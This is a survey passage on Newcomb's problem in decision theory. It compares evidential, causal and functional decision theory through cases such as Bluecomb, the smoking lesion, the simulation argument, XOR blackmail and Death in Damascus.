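The conclusion needs a further link between doing well and choosing rationally. *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* points out that one-boxers cannot just define a rational choice as one that maximises expected return, because "expected return" here means evidential expected value. Wells, the paper's author, suggests treating the argument as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers end up richer, and the proposed explanation is that EDT's advice to them is rational while CDT's advice to two-boxers is irrational.

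Causalists attribute the difference in winnings to what was in the boxes, since two-boxers had no million available when they chose. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a good predictor can make irrational people rich. Lewis agreed but preferred to call such people "pre-rewarded", since the money is in place before they act.

Wells supports this reply with a case called Bluecomb. An observer puts a million dollars in the opaque box for anyone with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and others tend to take both, one-boxers will be far richer on average. But everyone should still take both boxes, because each person knows her own eye colour and her choice gives her no further evidence about the money. On the causalist view, Newcomb's predictor also rewards a trait, such as a pattern in the brain that one-boxers tend to have.

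In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) challenges the claim that two-boxers lacked the opportunity to get rich. The paper starts from a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will. In one such example, a chip in Jones's brain can detect a neural pattern that must occur before Jones decides to vote for McCain. If the pattern occurs, a neurosurgeon will make Jones vote for Obama instead. It never occurs, and Jones votes for Obama unaided. Many philosophers say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

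Ahmed changes the buttons on the voting machine so that they pay out money. Button O adds $1,000 to Jones's account and button M adds nothing. Black wants to enrich anyone who presses M, so if the chip detects the pattern that must come before pressing M, he arranges for Jones to receive $1 million whichever button Jones presses. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M corresponds to one-boxing. By the reasoning about the election, Jones has no opportunity to press M without getting the million. But Black never interferes with Jones's choice of button, so Jones has an opportunity to press M, and therefore an opportunity to get the million.

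The argument works only against someone who accepts the usual verdict about the election. Ahmed also considers the objection that, without the pattern, Jones could not have pressed M at that moment. A two-boxer who raises this objection can still deny that Jones could have become rich, but must then also deny that he was free to choose either button.

### Poorer evidentialists with the same opportunities

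Lewis wanted a case that would turn the taunt against one-boxers, but concluded that no case of the same kind could exist. Suppose a predictor announces that it will leave a million for anyone it expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. The announcement contradicts itself, because whichever choice is irrational by that standard, taking one box or both, becomes excellent evidence of a million, and EDT then recommends it.

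Wells gets around this with a problem in two stages, in which a coin toss gives everyone the same opportunities. On heads, a box contains a $6,000 cheque, and on tails it contains a $4,000 invoice. The agent must take the box, but can choose whether to take it free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying is plainly foolish. After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay, then sets a light:

| | Predictor expects her to pay | Predictor expects her to take it free |
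|---|---|---|
| **Cheque in the box** | Light on or off at random | Light on |
| **Invoice in the box** | Light off | Light on or off at random |

Before choosing, the agent can look at the light or pay a $2,000 fee to avoid seeing it. If she thinks the predictor is perfect, EDT values her options for the box, leaving the fee aside, as follows:

| What she has seen | Paying $3,000 for the box | Taking it free |
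|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| **Light on** | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| **Light off** | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Before she sees the light, her choice is no evidence about what the box contains, so EDT respects dominance and recommends taking the box free. Once she sees the light, her choice becomes evidence about the contents. If the light is on, paying would be a sign that the predictor expected her to pay, in which case the box must contain the cheque. If it is off, taking the box free would be a sure sign that it contains the invoice. EDT therefore recommends paying whether the light is on or off.

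An evidentialist who foresees this will pay the $2,000 fee, take the box free, and lose $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist will look at the light, take the box free anyway, and gain $1,000 on average. (EDT likewise recommends paying not to look inside Newcomb's opaque box, because it would recommend taking both boxes once the agent had seen the contents.)

The evidentialist would not need to pay the fee if she could commit in advance to taking the box for free after seeing the light. Wells replies that the causal decision theorist cannot commit in advance either, so this inability does not explain why only the evidentialist loses money.

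In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed argues that Wells's example does not give a decision problem in which followers of EDT do worse with equal opportunities. Ahmed derives four possible problems from the example and maintains that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. Ahmed then offers a different case, in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up poorer.

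According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that the two agents are already in different positions when they decide whether to pay the fee, because one expects to follow EDT later and the other expects to follow CDT. Weatherson replies that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the evidentialist expects a full box and the causal decision theorist expects an empty one. If different expectations make the comparison unfair, they also undermine the original argument for one-boxing. This reply is persuasive against anyone who cites one-boxers' wealth as evidence for EDT, whatever the right analysis of Wells's example.

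Weatherson adds a case to which Ahmed's objection does not apply. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and publicly chooses Up or Down. A demon that has predicted her strategy, but has not seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. If her choice reveals nothing about the coin, the demon guesses at random. Her payoffs are:

| Coin and choice | Demon guesses correctly | Demon guesses wrongly |
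|---|---|---|
| **Heads, Up** | 40 | 400 |
| **Heads, Down** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tails, Up** | 28 | 40 |
| **Tails, Down** | 44 | 0 |

Any plausible theory recommends Up on heads. On tails, EDT recommends Down, because someone who plays Down reveals to the demon how the coin landed and gets 44, while someone who plays Up averages 34. An evidentialist receives 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. Gallow's causal theory recommends Up on tails as well. The demon then has to guess at random, and the agent averages 127, mostly because of the payoff of 400.

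If that payoff were below 60, EDT would do better overall. But the two theories disagree only about what to do on tails, when the agent can no longer get that payoff. Weatherson concludes that an argument from riches shows which theory would have been best to adopt at the start, and that an evidentialist who evaluates acts one at a time cannot consistently rely on it. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) also denies that the riches of one-boxers vindicate EDT, because EDT's success does not generalise to other problems.

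### Measuring the effect of holding a theory

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, compares decision theories by the average payoff a population would receive if a policymaker got everyone to follow a given theory, perhaps through education. In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, an agent's act cannot influence the prediction, but the theory she holds may, for example by affecting her body language or brain activity.

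Let *x* be the small prize and *z* the large one. Let *e* be the probability that the predictor would forecast two-boxing if everyone followed EDT, and *c* the probability if everyone followed CDT. Sjölander assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. Then

average payoff under EDT = *z*(1 − *e*)

average payoff under CDT = *x* + *z*(1 − *c*).

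The effect on the forecast of switching everyone from EDT to CDT is Δ = *c* − *e*. The second average minus the first is *x* − *z*Δ, so CDT outperforms EDT exactly when Δ < *x*/*z*. With the usual prizes, this threshold is 0.001.

| Effect on the forecast, Δ | Which theory does better | Difference in average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | CDT | $1,000 |
| 0.001 | Neither | $0 |
| 0.5 | EDT | $499,000 |
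| 1 | EDT | $999,000 |

Δ has the same threshold as *g*, but *g* can be 1 when Δ is zero, so a record of perfect predictions does not show which theory would earn more if adopted. Suppose everyone over fifty follows CDT, everyone younger follows EDT, and the predictor checks only each person's age. It is right about everyone, so *g* is 1. But if a policymaker converted the whole population to EDT or to CDT, the forecasts would stay the same. Δ is therefore zero, and CDT would earn each person $1,000 more than EDT. If the predictor instead examines people's reasoning and would notice any conversion, Δ can be 1 and EDT earns far more.

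A two-boxer can accept all this arithmetic, because the two-boxer's claim is about what to do once the forecast is fixed. Sjölander's measure ranks theories by what would happen if people adopted them before the forecast, and CDT already recommends becoming a one-boxer at that stage if doing so would influence the predictor.

### The smoking lesion

The standard objection to EDT, like Nozick's inheritance case, concerns a choice that is evidence of something bad but doesn't cause it. In the usual version of the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes cancer and inclines people to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Suppose that an agent values smoking at 10 units and cancer at −1,000, and that everyone with the lesion gets cancer. Suppose also that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, and that she initially gives herself a 50% chance of having it.

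| | Lesion | No lesion | EDT's value | CDT's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smoke** | −990 | 10 | −790 | −490 |
| **Abstain** | −1,000 | 0 | −200 | −500 |

EDT values smoking at 0.8 × (−990) + 0.2 × 10, or −790, and abstaining at 0.2 × (−1,000), or −200, so it seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about her genes. CDT uses the same 50% chance for both acts and favours smoking by 10 units. Most decision theorists think she should smoke, and functional decision theory also recommends smoking. Sjölander proves that CDT performs at least as well as EDT whenever agents have accurate beliefs and their theory affects their payoffs only through their acts. Both conditions can hold here, because adopting a decision theory doesn't cause the lesion.

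An evidentialist can accept the recommendation to abstain or deny that EDT makes it. *Did EDT get it right all along?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the recommendation and argues that avoiding the bad news is correct in medical versions of Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Ellery Eells denied in the early 1980s that EDT recommends abstaining.

### The tickle defence

Eells argued that a lesion could make a rational person smoke only by working through her beliefs and desires, for example by giving her a craving. If she already knows she has the craving, her decision to smoke gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Suppose 80% of people with her craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. EDT's value for smoking is still −790, but its value for abstaining falls to −800, so EDT recommends smoking.

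In the general version of the defence, a "metatickle" *T* is a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Khan sets out the reasoning in steps. If a common cause *K* influences her act *A* only through those attitudes, then, once she knows *T*, learning whether *K* is present would not change the probability of *A*:

P(*A* | *T* and *K*) = P(*A* | *T* and not *K*).

Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so learning *A* would not change the probability of *K* either. The act therefore gives her no evidence about any state, such as cancer, that was correlated with it only because of *K*. Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. Once an agent knows the attitudes on which the predictor based its forecast, her choice gives her no further evidence about the million, so *g* is zero and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

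The argument assumes that the agent can learn all this about herself before she chooses. Brian Skyrms tested the idea with a model of deliberation in which she becomes more inclined towards whichever act EDT currently values more highly. As she approaches certainty about either act, *g* shrinks towards zero. If she starts undecided, *g* is large and she leans towards one box. But as she becomes more confident that she will take one box, *g* falls to 0.001, where the two acts have equal value. She then stops deliberating, almost but not entirely sure that she will take one box.

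Huttegger argues that the agent has no reason to stop deliberating when the two acts reach equal value, because she may learn more by examining her own motives as long as her act would still be evidence about the box. In Huttegger's model, *g* therefore keeps shrinking. Once it falls below 0.001, EDT values two-boxing more highly, and her inclination reverses. She ends up certain that she will take both boxes and, in one version of the model, that the opaque box is empty whatever she does.

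Lewis objected that decision theory should also guide people who don't fully know their own minds. Huttegger answers that a comparison of EDT and CDT should consider each theory at its best, but accepts that the reconciliation can fail if the agent thinks the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can discover by reflection. Khan finds another limit in Death in Damascus, where an agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has probably gone to whichever city it predicted she would choose. The result of her deliberation can depend on exactly how the evidential link fades, and EDT may not reach the same answer as CDT.

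A perfect predictor also blocks the tickle defence. If the agent is certain that the forecast matches her act, learning about her own motives cannot make her less certain. As long as she gives each act a probability above zero, *g* remains 1 and EDT still favours one box. In Huttegger's model, too, deliberation moves the agent towards one box when the correlation is perfect, and it can lead her to two boxes only if she starts with some doubt about the match. An evidentialist can therefore use the tickle defence to justify smoking and still take one box against a perfect predictor.

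## Causal theories that take one box

CDT recommends taking both boxes because the agent's choice has no influence on the forecast. Some philosophers keep CDT's rule but argue that her choice does have influence. They trace this influence to either a decision she made before the forecast or a simulation of her that the predictor runs. If they are right, she can influence whether the million is there, so causal dominance does not rule out taking one box.

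### The decision as a common cause

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues for taking one box, after defending two-boxing since 1976. The argument uses causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly influences the second. The usual graph of Newcomb's problem has one arrow from the act to the payout and another from the forecast to the payout. No arrow connects the act and the forecast, so CDT treats them as independent and recommends taking two boxes.

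Spohn adds a variable for the agent's decision, meaning the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention to take one box or both. The decision causes the act. CDT's advice then depends on what causes the forecast:

| Graph | What influences the forecast | What influences the act | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | Nothing in the graph | Nothing in the graph | Two boxes |
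| **Eells's** | An earlier trait of the agent | Her decision, which the same trait influences | Two boxes |
| **Spohn's** | Her decision | Her decision | One box |

The middle row is the causal picture behind Eells's tickle defence. In Spohn's graph, the decision is itself the common cause of forecast and act. Let *r* be the probability that the forecast matches her decision, whichever way she decides. Then

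CEV(decide on one box) = *r* × 1,000,000

CEV(decide on both boxes) = (1 − *r*) × 1,001,000 + *r* × 1,000.

These sums are the same as EDT's, but *r* now measures how much the decision influences the forecast. With a perfect predictor, deciding on one box is worth $1,000,000 and deciding on both is worth $1,000.

Spohn also shows how to return to a graph without the decision. The act and the forecast remain correlated when their common cause, the decision, is left out, and Spohn represents this correlation with an arrow from the act to the forecast. The arrow looks like backwards causation but stands only for the omitted common cause. Its direction matters because an agent choosing an act ignores any arrow that points into it. If the arrow followed the order of events and ran from forecast to act, the agent would ignore it and CDT would recommend two boxes again. Spohn justifies the other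 direction by arguing that the timing of the two effects doesn't affect the causal structure.

A two-boxer can object that once the agent has decided on one box, her act still cannot influence the forecast, so she would gain $1,000 by taking both. Spohn replies that she has no separate choice left to make, because an agent cannot coherently expect to decide the same act twice. If she expects to decide again in front of the boxes, she has not decided yet.

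Unlike EDT, Spohn's theory still advises smoking in the smoking lesion case. The advice changes only if the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. A rational agent who knew this would not want to smoke and so would not smoke.

Spohn finds the argument even more convincing in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin makes the drinker sick for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the reward does not depend on drinking. By noon the agent has no reason to drink, so it seems she cannot honestly intend to. Spohn advises her to decide before midnight that she will drink, refuse to reconsider, and drink.

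The scientist explicitly asks for an early decision, but someone facing Newcomb's boxes may hear about them only after the forecast. Spohn suggests that a rational agent was committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. Similarly, someone may have a settled view on whether polar bears live in Africa without ever having wondered. Spohn concedes that this "may be the weak part" of the account. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn and supports one-boxing in a different way, by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model. Functional decision theory also relies on a non-causal link, subjunctive dependence.

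### Decisions that take time

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to repair the weak part by treating a decision as a process that has already begun when the predictor examines the agent and ends only when she acts. They compare it to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, yet a golfer who plans to skip it will hit the ball badly. A golfer with a sore shoulder who reasons that she may as well stop swinging, because the ball is already struck well or badly, will keep hitting bad shots.

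On this view, the agent's rationality unifies the stages of her decision, because a rational decision must cohere with her other beliefs and desires. The predictor detects the early stages, which also lead to her act. Viger and colleagues therefore reinterpret Spohn's common cause as the first stage of the decision. They accept the argument for taking both boxes if the agent falls ill and a friend nobody has examined takes her place, since the friend's decision has no connection to the prediction.

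In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) objects that both accounts conflict with common sense, because people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a very different conclusion. An agent with plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes may do the same.

Viger and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that if an agent talks herself into one-boxing but plans to switch at the last moment, she will show telltale signs of the switch, and the predictor will leave the box empty. This reply always holds against a perfect predictor, who foresees every change of mind. But it shows only that the forecast matches her later deliberation, not that her later deliberation influences the forecast. Viger and colleagues accept that the final choice "does not cause there to be a million dollars in the box". They say it reveals what kind of person she is, which a two-boxer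 would count only as evidence.

Coherence does not settle the matter either, because a lifelong two-boxer who takes both boxes acts consistently with her past. The golf analogy would help if an agent who started out as a one-boxer were unable to take both boxes, just as a golfer is unable to strike the ball well and then stop the swing dead. Whether she is unable to do so when facing a perfect predictor depends on what it means to be able to act otherwise.

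### An agent who may be the simulation

The argument from simulation needs no early decision. Suppose the predictor scans the agent, runs a detailed simulation of her deliberation, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. If the simulated agent has the same thoughts as the original, neither can tell which she is. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer work through the consequences for CDT in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

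If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If she is the original, it costs her $1,000. With credence one half in each,

CEV(one box) − CEV(both boxes) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500.

One-boxing can be better even if she thinks she is probably not the simulation. If her credence that she is the simulation is *s*, one-boxing is better whenever 1,000,000*s* exceeds 1,000(1 − *s*), that is, whenever *s* is greater than 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

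Dominance no longer favours either option. Neal lists the original's winnings in each case:

| | She is the original, and the simulation took one box | She is the original, and the simulation took both | She is the simulation, and the original will take one box | She is the simulation, and the original will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
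| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is better in the first two columns and one-boxing is better in the last two, so a causal decision theorist who takes one box violates no dominance principle.

EDT also recommends one box here, but by a different margin. Neal calculates that if the predictor is right with probability *R*, EDT favours one-boxing by $999,000 × *R*, while CDT favours it by $499,500 whatever *R* is. EDT's margin is different because it also counts her choice as evidence about the other instance of her. With a perfect predictor, EDT's margin is twice CDT's, because each of the two instances makes a choice worth $499,500.

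In Spohn's argument, the agent influences both the forecast and the act through a single decision, whereas an agent who may be a simulation influences only one of them and doesn't know which.

### Two boxes for ordinary predictors, one for simulators

Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem, but that the answer depends on how the predictor works. A realistic predictor could be modestly accurate by sorting people into categories. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor is right 80% of the time. It might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. EDT recommends taking one box, since 80% is well above the accuracy it requires.

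Neal recommends taking both boxes. The predictor learned from the earlier choices of the agent's neighbours, and the agent doesn't know which of many shared influences connect her choice to theirs. Neal argues that she should take both boxes anyway, because that would be the right choice if she knew the influences, whatever they were. Neal quotes Ahmed, who answers an argument of this kind in the same way that evidentialists answer the argument about the friend behind the glass. Neal's realistic examples make two-boxing more intuitive, but an evidentialist can accept every detail of them and still take one box.

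Neal also criticises an example that Viger and colleagues use to make two-boxers look foolish. On a game show, an oracle who is right 99% of the time asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She says yes, takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal points out that she knew how philosophy students usually choose, so before choosing she could have worked out that the box was empty. Her choice gave her no new evidence about its contents, so EDT would also have recommended taking both boxes.

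A predictor could not reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99% by sorting people into categories, because someone's choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal concludes that a predictor this accurate would have to simulate people's thoughts in detail. Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that anything that works the same way as a mind has the same experiences. The simulated person would then be conscious and unable to tell that she was simulated, so CDT would recommend one box. If Neal is right, the intuition that one should take one box against a nearly infallible predictor does not favour EDT over CDT.

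An imperfect predictor might run several simulations and go by the majority. Neal considers three simulations, and supposes that the original and each simulation independently take one box with probability *p*. The original's average winnings are highest, at $1,000,000.08, when *p* is about 0.99983. The extra eight cents come from the rare occasions when the original takes both boxes after at least two of the simulations took one. Neal uses this result to reject the idea that an agent should treat all her instances as one person who must always choose alike.

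Neal doubts that a perfect predictor could exist, or that anyone could be certain of having met one, and so does not discuss such predictors. Quantum mechanics rules out an exact copy of the physical state of a human brain. But a predictor could copy an artificial intelligence that runs on an ordinary computer in an artificial environment, and so forecast its choice without error. Neal leaves open whether the original and the copy would be two conscious beings or one. If a perfect simulation were not distinct from the original, the forecast would in some sense not come before the choice.

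### When CDT agrees with the best plan

The calculation with credence one half covers only the simplest case. Cooper and colleagues ask whether suitable *self-locating beliefs* (an agent's beliefs about which instance of herself she is) can always make CDT agree with the policy that was best in advance. A policy assigns a probability to each act, and the best policy in advance is the one with the highest expected value conditional on the agent's following it. EDT applies the same standard to acts.

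Consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It could achieve this by tossing a coin. On heads, it fills the box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. There are three positions the agent might occupy: the original after heads, the original after tails, and the simulation after tails. A rule called *generalised thirding* sets her credence in each position in proportion to the number of instances of her that she should expect to find there. Each position gets one third, and CDT favours one box by

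1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 ≈ 332,667.

A rival rule, *halfing*, gives heads and tails one half each. Her credence that she is the simulation is then one quarter, and CDT favours one box by $249,250.

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that, when every relevant part of the world is an exact copy of the agent, the best policy in advance is always ratifiable under CDT with generalised thirding. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to cases where other things depend on her policy less directly, such as a twin who reasons similarly but is more indecisive. Their rule gives each position *s* the credence

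C(*s*) = *w*(*s*)*N*(*s*) / Σ *w*(*s*′)*N*(*s*′).

Here *N*(*s*) is the expected number of times that position occurs, and the weight *w*(*s*) reflects how strongly behaviour there responds to small changes in her policy. They prove that if this dependence is differentiable (roughly, smooth), a policy is ratifiable exactly when no slight shift towards any act would raise its expected value, as calculated in advance. The best policy is therefore always ratifiable, since no shift can improve on it.

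In Newcomb's problem, only the best policy passes. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability *x*, and a perfectly faithful simulation independently does the same. Her expected winnings in advance are

1,000,000*x* + 1,000(1 − *x*).

They rise with *x* at a constant rate of 999,000, so every policy except certain one-boxing leaves room for improvement.

In other problems, CDT also permits worse policies. For example, a prisoner called Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, who chooses twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. The twin counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which has an expected value of 2.19. But never cooperating (2.08) and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 (1.68) are also ratifiable, and the latter is the worst policy available to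 her. So although the theorem shows that CDT permits the best policy, it doesn't show that an agent who follows CDT will find it.

The theorem also does not cover dependence with sudden jumps. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in at least one such problem, CDT rejects the best policy under any reasonable self-locating beliefs. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of her that might exist, believes that her choice affects what that copy does, and gives no credence to positions that cannot occur. Nozick's rule about random choice creates such a jump, because the box is full if the agent is certain to take one box and empty if she randomises even slightly. The general theorem therefore does not apply to that version of Newcomb's problem, although the simple calculation still favours one box if the agent does not randomise.

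### Whose money, and what kind of predictor

In the simulation argument, the agent's payoff is the original's winnings, even if she is the simulation. An agent who cares only about those winnings will take one box. But she may care only about the money she herself will receive. A simulation receives nothing whatever it does, so one-boxing gains her nothing if she is the simulation and costs her $1,000 if she is the original. CDT then favours two boxes by $500, so both instances take both boxes and the original leaves with $1,000.

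Neal finds it bizarre for the simulation to be indifferent to the original, since their thoughts are nearly identical and the simulation is never sure that she is not the original. Neal also doubts that this indifference is coherent, because a person changes from minute to minute, and anyone indifferent to a near-duplicate should be equally indifferent to her own future self. These are reasons to care about the original, but they come from ethics and the theory of personal identity. In the usual statement of Newcomb's problem, the agent is assumed only to want money, so the simulation argument needs a further assumption about who she wants the money for.

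It also requires that she cannot tell which instance she is. If the simulation were crude enough for her to notice, she could take one box as the simulation and both as the original, and the original would leave with $1,001,000. The forecast would then be wrong, so a perfect predictor cannot rely on such a simulation.

A perfect predictor need not simulate anyone, however. If age determines who takes both boxes, the predictor that checks only people's ages is right about everyone, yet neither causal argument for taking one box applies to it. Age influences both the decision and the forecast, as the earlier trait does in Eells's graph, and there is no simulation that the agent could mistake herself for. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, even to someone who is certain that the forecast matches her choice. Both arguments for taking one box thus depend on how the predictor works rather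 than on how accurate it is.

To get around this limit, Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps treat anything as a copy of herself if she believes it will act exactly as she does, even when it is only a prediction in someone else's mind. That is hard to accept when the prediction comes from a list of ages, because someone reading the rules and weighing her options has good reason to think she is not an entry in a list.

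The suggestion may also bring back the smoking lesion problem. The theorem applies whatever the source of the dependence, so a lesion whose presence depends evidentially on the agent's policy can replace the predictor. CDT with the matching self-locating beliefs would then recommend not smoking. Spohn and Neal both keep causal reasoning to avoid this recommendation.

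## Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) uses one rule to recommend both taking one box against Newcomb's predictor and smoking in the lesion case. An agent who follows it regards her decision as the output of a mathematical function, and chooses the output that has the best results wherever that output matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) describes FDT as a generalisation of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

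### Two calculators

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be almost sure the other does too, although neither influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays *subjunctively depend* on the function the calculators are computing.

This dependence does not require a common cause. Two calculators on Earth share some history, but humans and aliens could discover arithmetic independently and build calculators that agree. Correlation alone does not establish dependence. A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the Parisian owner had bought a green one. Causal dependence is a special case. If the Paris calculator had displayed a different number, a scribe copying its answer would have written that number instead.

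Newcomb's predictor resembles the second calculator. It has an accurate model of how the agent decides, so its forecast and her act both depend on the output of her decision function. If she is deterministic and the model is perfect, the forecast always matches the act. A lesion contains no model of her decision, so whether she gets cancer does not depend on that output.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even CDT treats the two cases differently if the agent can commit in advance. It recommends an early commitment to take one box, but not a commitment never to smoke, which would leave her risk of cancer unchanged.

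### Changing the output instead of the act

FDT, CDT and EDT all weigh outcomes by their probabilities, but they differ in what the agent supposes when she considers an act. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that makes the difference easy to see. In a graph of what depends on what, do(X = x) means setting the variable X to x, updating everything downstream of X, and leaving the rest alone. Let F be the agent's decision function and *i* its inputs, which include her beliefs, goals and observations. If FEV is the value that FDT assigns to an act, then

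EEV(A) = Σ C(S | A) × V(AS)

CEV(A) = Σ C(S | do(act = A)) × V(AS)

FEV(A) = Σ C(S | do(F(*i*) = A)) × V(AS).

The graph for FDT must show mathematical dependence as well as causal dependence. It also contains a variable for the output of the function the agent is computing. She can represent this output without yet knowing what it is, so including it is not viciously circular.

Suppose the predictor is perfect. If F outputs "one box", the agent takes one box, and the predictor forecasts this and fills it. If F outputs "both boxes", she takes both, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. Therefore

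FEV(one box) = 1 × 1,000,000 + 0 × 0 = 1,000,000

FEV(both boxes) = 0 × 1,001,000 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,000.

If *q* is again the agent's credence that the million is there, the three theories compare as follows:

| | What the agent changes in supposition | What changes with it | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | Her belief about her act | Whatever her act is evidence about | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
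| **CDT** | Her act | The effects of her act | 1,000,000*q* | 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 |
| **FDT** | Her function's output | Whatever depends on that output | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, FDT values one box at $990,000 and both at $11,000.

Spohn's causal argument for one box gives the same figures, but it works only if the agent made her decision before the forecast. FDT does not require this, because the output of a function is not an event that happens at a particular time. An FDT agent can first hear of the boxes after the predictor has filled them and still take only one, without believing that anything travels back in time.

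Under FDT, an agent who is sure that she will take one box, and so that the million is there, still has no reason to take both. For her to take both, her function would have to output "both boxes", and then the predictor would have left the box empty. One-boxing is therefore ratifiable under FDT, though not under CDT.

FDT and EDT recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem but different choices in a case called XOR ("exclusive or") blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, perfect predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she will not pay. She receives the letter. Paying would now be conclusive evidence that she has no termites, so EDT values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, and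 recommends paying.

Under FDT, her output affects whether the letter arrives but not whether she has termites. Let *t* be the probability of termites before any letter comes. If her output is "pay", the letter comes only when the house has no termites, so her expected cost is 1,000,000*t* + 1,000(1 − *t*). If her output is "refuse", her expected cost is 1,000,000*t*. FDT therefore recommends refusing, as CDT does.

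### A third standard of dominance

A two-boxer imagines the agent's act changing while the forecast stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They think the agent should hold fixed the relation between the forecast and her act instead of the forecast itself. On this view, dominance reasoning applies only when the states do not depend on the output of her decision function.

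| States | Is the act evidence about the state? | Does the act influence the state? | Does the state depend on the function's output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Windshield broken or unbroken** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Lesion present or absent** | Yes | No | No |
| **Million in the box or not** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Predictor correct or mistaken** | No | Yes | No |

By this standard, two-boxing does not dominate, because whether the million is in the box depends on the output. Whether the predictor is correct is independent of the output, so an agent may compare acts across the states "correct" and "mistaken". If the predictor is fallible, neither act dominates. If it is perfect, the agent gives "mistaken" probability zero. In the remaining state, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so one-boxing dominates in FDT's sense. FDT never selects an act that is dominated in this sense,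 for the same reason that CDT never selects a causally dominated one.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance cannot be a neutral test of decision theories, because each way of supposing that an act is performed has its own notion of dominance. That seems right, but it also means that FDT does not reconcile one-boxing with the dominance principle that two-boxers find persuasive. That principle holds fixed everything the agent cannot causally affect, and FDT violates it while satisfying a different principle of the same name.

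The new principle is not arbitrary. It rules out the moviegoer's argument for refusing the extortionist, as any plausible version must. It also allows the dominance argument for smoking, which EDT's version blocks unless the tickle defence works. A two-boxer can accept all of this and still ask why mathematical dependence should matter when the boxes are already full or empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare theories by how much utility their followers obtain. They limit the comparison to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how she decides. They admit that they cannot yet define fairness formally. For example, someone could keep a copy of an FDT agent and punish anybody who acts as the copy does. This game fits the informal description of fairness because only acts matter, yet an FDT agent always loses it.

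### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper drew a decision problem from an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo, and finds Death waiting there. In the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), Death tells the agent that it is coming for her tomorrow. Death is a perfect predictor, has already predicted where she will be, and must go where it predicted. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she values survival at $1,000.

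| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay in Damascus** | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Flee to Aleppo** | $999 | −$1 |

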